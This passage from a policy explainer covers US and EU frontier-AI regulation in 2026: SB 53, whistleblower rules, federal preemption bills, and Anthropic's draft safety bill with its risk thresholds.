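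The penalties differ enormously. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A $1 million fine wouldn't influence a launch, although the publicity and the lawsuit might. After a year of revenue at that rate, the largest possible European fine would be about $2 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which matters more than any fine if the model is still doing harm.

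California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to violate its own published framework, which no internal rule can do. But the law applies only to the current version, and the company can change the framework at any time if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. So the law couldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping a pause pledge. It could only have required the company to explain the change, which Anthropic did anyway.

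Anthropic and OpenAI also now each have two documents, one for legal compliance and one describing their more ambitious voluntary practices. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The arrangement is reasonable, since a company that risked a fine for every ambitious promise would make fewer of them. But a court might not enforce a strict rule in the voluntary document.

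Whether a company separates or embeds its safety work can affect who gets whistleblower protection. SB 53's special protections are for employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A tester on a standalone safety team plainly qualifies, but an engineer who works on training data and notices something alarming might have to argue that they do too. A company that makes its builders responsible for safety, and writes this into their job descriptions, probably gives many more employees legal protection when they report concerns. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. Anthropic's policy, updated in early 2026, lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation before they decide to report it. This helps in the many cases where an employee is worried but not sure.

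The White House accord covers the outside audits that SB 53 doesn't require, but a company that ignored it would face only embarrassment.

### Federal attempts to override state law

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the states' AI rules, and the proposals were becoming more favorable to the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some of those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these federal actions is a statute.

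The leading bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their first draft, from June. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to let licensed auditors, with full access to records, staff and systems, check every six months whether they were following their safety plans. The penalty would have been up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that left one violation uncorrected for a quarter might have owed about $90 million.

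The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

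Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

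Under this draft the model goes ahead unless the government proves its case, the reverse of the default OpenAI proposed for its own training runs. Wiblin objects that a court order would lapse after 45 days and the government would then have to prove its case again. He would at least let state attorneys general go to the same court, so that one unwilling official in Washington couldn't block every attempt. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part about state laws. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now opposes broad federal override. The five principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

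Technology companies have a fair complaint about differing state rules. Matt Schruers, who leads an industry association, warned at a panel on 1 December that states might define the same AI product differently and that smaller firms would struggle most with this. The complaint applies less to frontier developers, which are few and rich. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to any three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce a bill that would require safety protocols and incident reports and protect employees who disclose problems.

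Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster than Congress. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, see bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but consider their scope and timing uncertain. The state laws stand unless a court strikes them down, and New York's takes effect on 1 January.
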